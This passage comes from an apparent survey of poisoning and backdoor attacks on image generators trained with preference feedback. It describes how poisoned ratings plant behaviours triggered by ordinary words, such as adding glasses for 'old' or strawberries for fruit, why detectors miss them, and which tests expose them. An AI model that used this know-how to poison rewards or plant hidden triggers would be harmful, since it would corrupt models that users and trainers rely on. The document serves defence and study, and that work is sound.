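Using less than a tenth of the votes lowered performance by about three percentage points. A smaller set from known sources may therefore be worth the loss, if it still covers the kinds of pictures users want.

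If the encoder is frozen, training the small network on top takes relatively little compute. A trainer could repeat that training with one source left out each time and see whether a suspicious preference disappears, though none of the studies here tested this. The method would look for the joint effect of a source's pairs, which the detectors above miss when they examine pairs one at a time.

### What to check in the reward model

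*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a simple test for backdoors in reward models that score text. The tester scores the same pair of answers twice, with and without a suspected trigger in the prompt. If the trigger reverses the order of the scores, the reward model has a backdoor for that trigger.

The same idea should work for pictures. A tester could prepare pairs of portraits that differ only in whether the person wears glasses, then have the reward model score them for "an old man" and for "a man". In the BadReward experiments, clean reward models scored the portrait with glasses higher for "old" in about half of the pairs, and poisoned ones did so in about 90%, so a hundred pairs would be more than enough to distinguish them. The test works even if every poisoned picture looked innocent, because it measures what the reward model learned without relying on the training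 pictures.

Clean reward models can also have preferences far from 50%, so a strong preference doesn't prove poisoning. One clean model scored the accident picture without blood higher in 92% of pairs. Comparing the suspect model with one trained on trusted ratings is safer than using a fixed limit. The tester also has to think of the right phrase and feature, so it makes sense to begin with common subjects and with features that would do the most harm, such as skin colour, violence and brands.

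### What to check in the generator's pictures

The triggers in BadReward are ordinary words, so normal use sets them off. The damage is therefore wider than with a rare character as the trigger, but also easier to detect. A trainer can generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise before and after preference training, group them by subject and count what has changed. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GRPO, 20 pictures of fruit would include about one with strawberries before the attack and about 18 after it. Repeating the comparison during training could catch a gradual rise early.

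The reward alone doesn't show whether training is going well. Ban and colleagues saw this in training runs that involved no attacker. The reward kept rising while the pictures first stopped improving and then got worse. When they trained another open model, Ideogram 4, on their preference reward alone, the judge preferred its pictures to the original's only 27% of the time.

To remedy this, they examined 205 cases in which a trained model had done worse than the original and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They used a vision-language model to check for both during training, comparing images with the original model's where a fault was hard to judge from one image alone. If it found a fault, the image received no bonus from the preference reward. This method won 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6%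 when they instead gave the generator extra points for avoiding the faults.

Ban and colleagues also penalised unrequested additions, which might help against BadReward. They applied this penalty only to prompts that leave little room for invention, about 31% of their training prompts, because applying it everywhere made pictures plain. It probably wouldn't stop a model from adding glasses to "an old man laughing", since that prompt leaves room for them. They designed these measures against accidental faults and didn't test them against poisoning.

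People should also check automatic judges by looking at a sample of the pictures. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that vision-language models from two different families made the same kind of mistakes, and both missed many errors that people noticed. Using several judges, as Duan and colleagues did, is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, although recognising a strawberry is easier than many tasks.

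A generator can also develop unexpected tendencies without an attack. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that preference training made a generator add people nobody had asked for and drift towards an anime style, because its reward model happened to score both highly. An attacker could have caused either effect. Since the images alone can't distinguish poisoning from accidental bias, it can help to compare reward models trained with and without a suspicious data source.

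### Clean ratings and earlier poison

Duan and colleagues suggest that RLHF on clean ratings may weaken or undo poisoning from an earlier stage, such as an attack on the training images. They give this as one reason to attack the ratings.

This is plausible because raters tend to prefer pictures that match the prompt, so a generator that draws a cat for "dog" would lose comparisons and could learn to stop drawing cats. This can happen only if the prompts used in preference training trigger the poisoned behavior. If a backdoor needs a rare character and none of those prompts contains it, the generator never draws the target image during that training, so the reward model can't penalize it. Clean ratings may therefore work better against a corrupted common word than against a rare trigger.

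In the language-model experiments, clean preference training left traces of a backdoor that later poison could revive, so an owner who finds signs of a backdoor shouldn't rely on clean RLHF to remove it. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers with different triggers. Under DPO, each trigger had its own effect, but when a prompt contained both, the later attacker's poison dominated. If image generators behave the same way, the most recent round of ratings matters most.

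### The three kinds of attack compared

| | Poisoned training images | Model backdoors | Poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Pictures or captions | Weights, or the program that trains them | Rated pictures or the ratings themselves |
| Access needed | A way into the training set | A copy of the model and a way to distribute it | A way into the rating process or a preference dataset, and knowledge of the encoder for clean-label attacks |
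| What the model learns from | Captioned pictures | The attacker's own training or direct edits | Scores for its own pictures, or preference pairs in DPO |
| How the effect grows | With the number or share of poisoned examples and how often training repeats them | The attacker brings it to full strength before release | Gradually as GRPO rewards the target, or directly from the pairs in DPO |
| Checks that apply | File fingerprints, caption checks, patterns across pictures, a small training run | Comparison with the original files, trigger detectors, a rebuild from a trusted copy | Records of who supplied pictures and ratings, paired tests of the reward model, pictures from before and after training |

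The attack categories can overlap in a finished model. After preference training, a generator that adds glasses whenever the prompt contains "old" has a backdoor in its weights, and someone who downloads it can't tell whether a caption, an edit or a rating caused it. Detectors for triggered prompts are poorly suited to this kind of backdoor, because "old", "cat" and "fruit" are common in the clean prompts used to train them. Comparing the generator's images with the original model's is more promising. The trainer, who still has the ratings and the reward model, can investigate much further than any later user.
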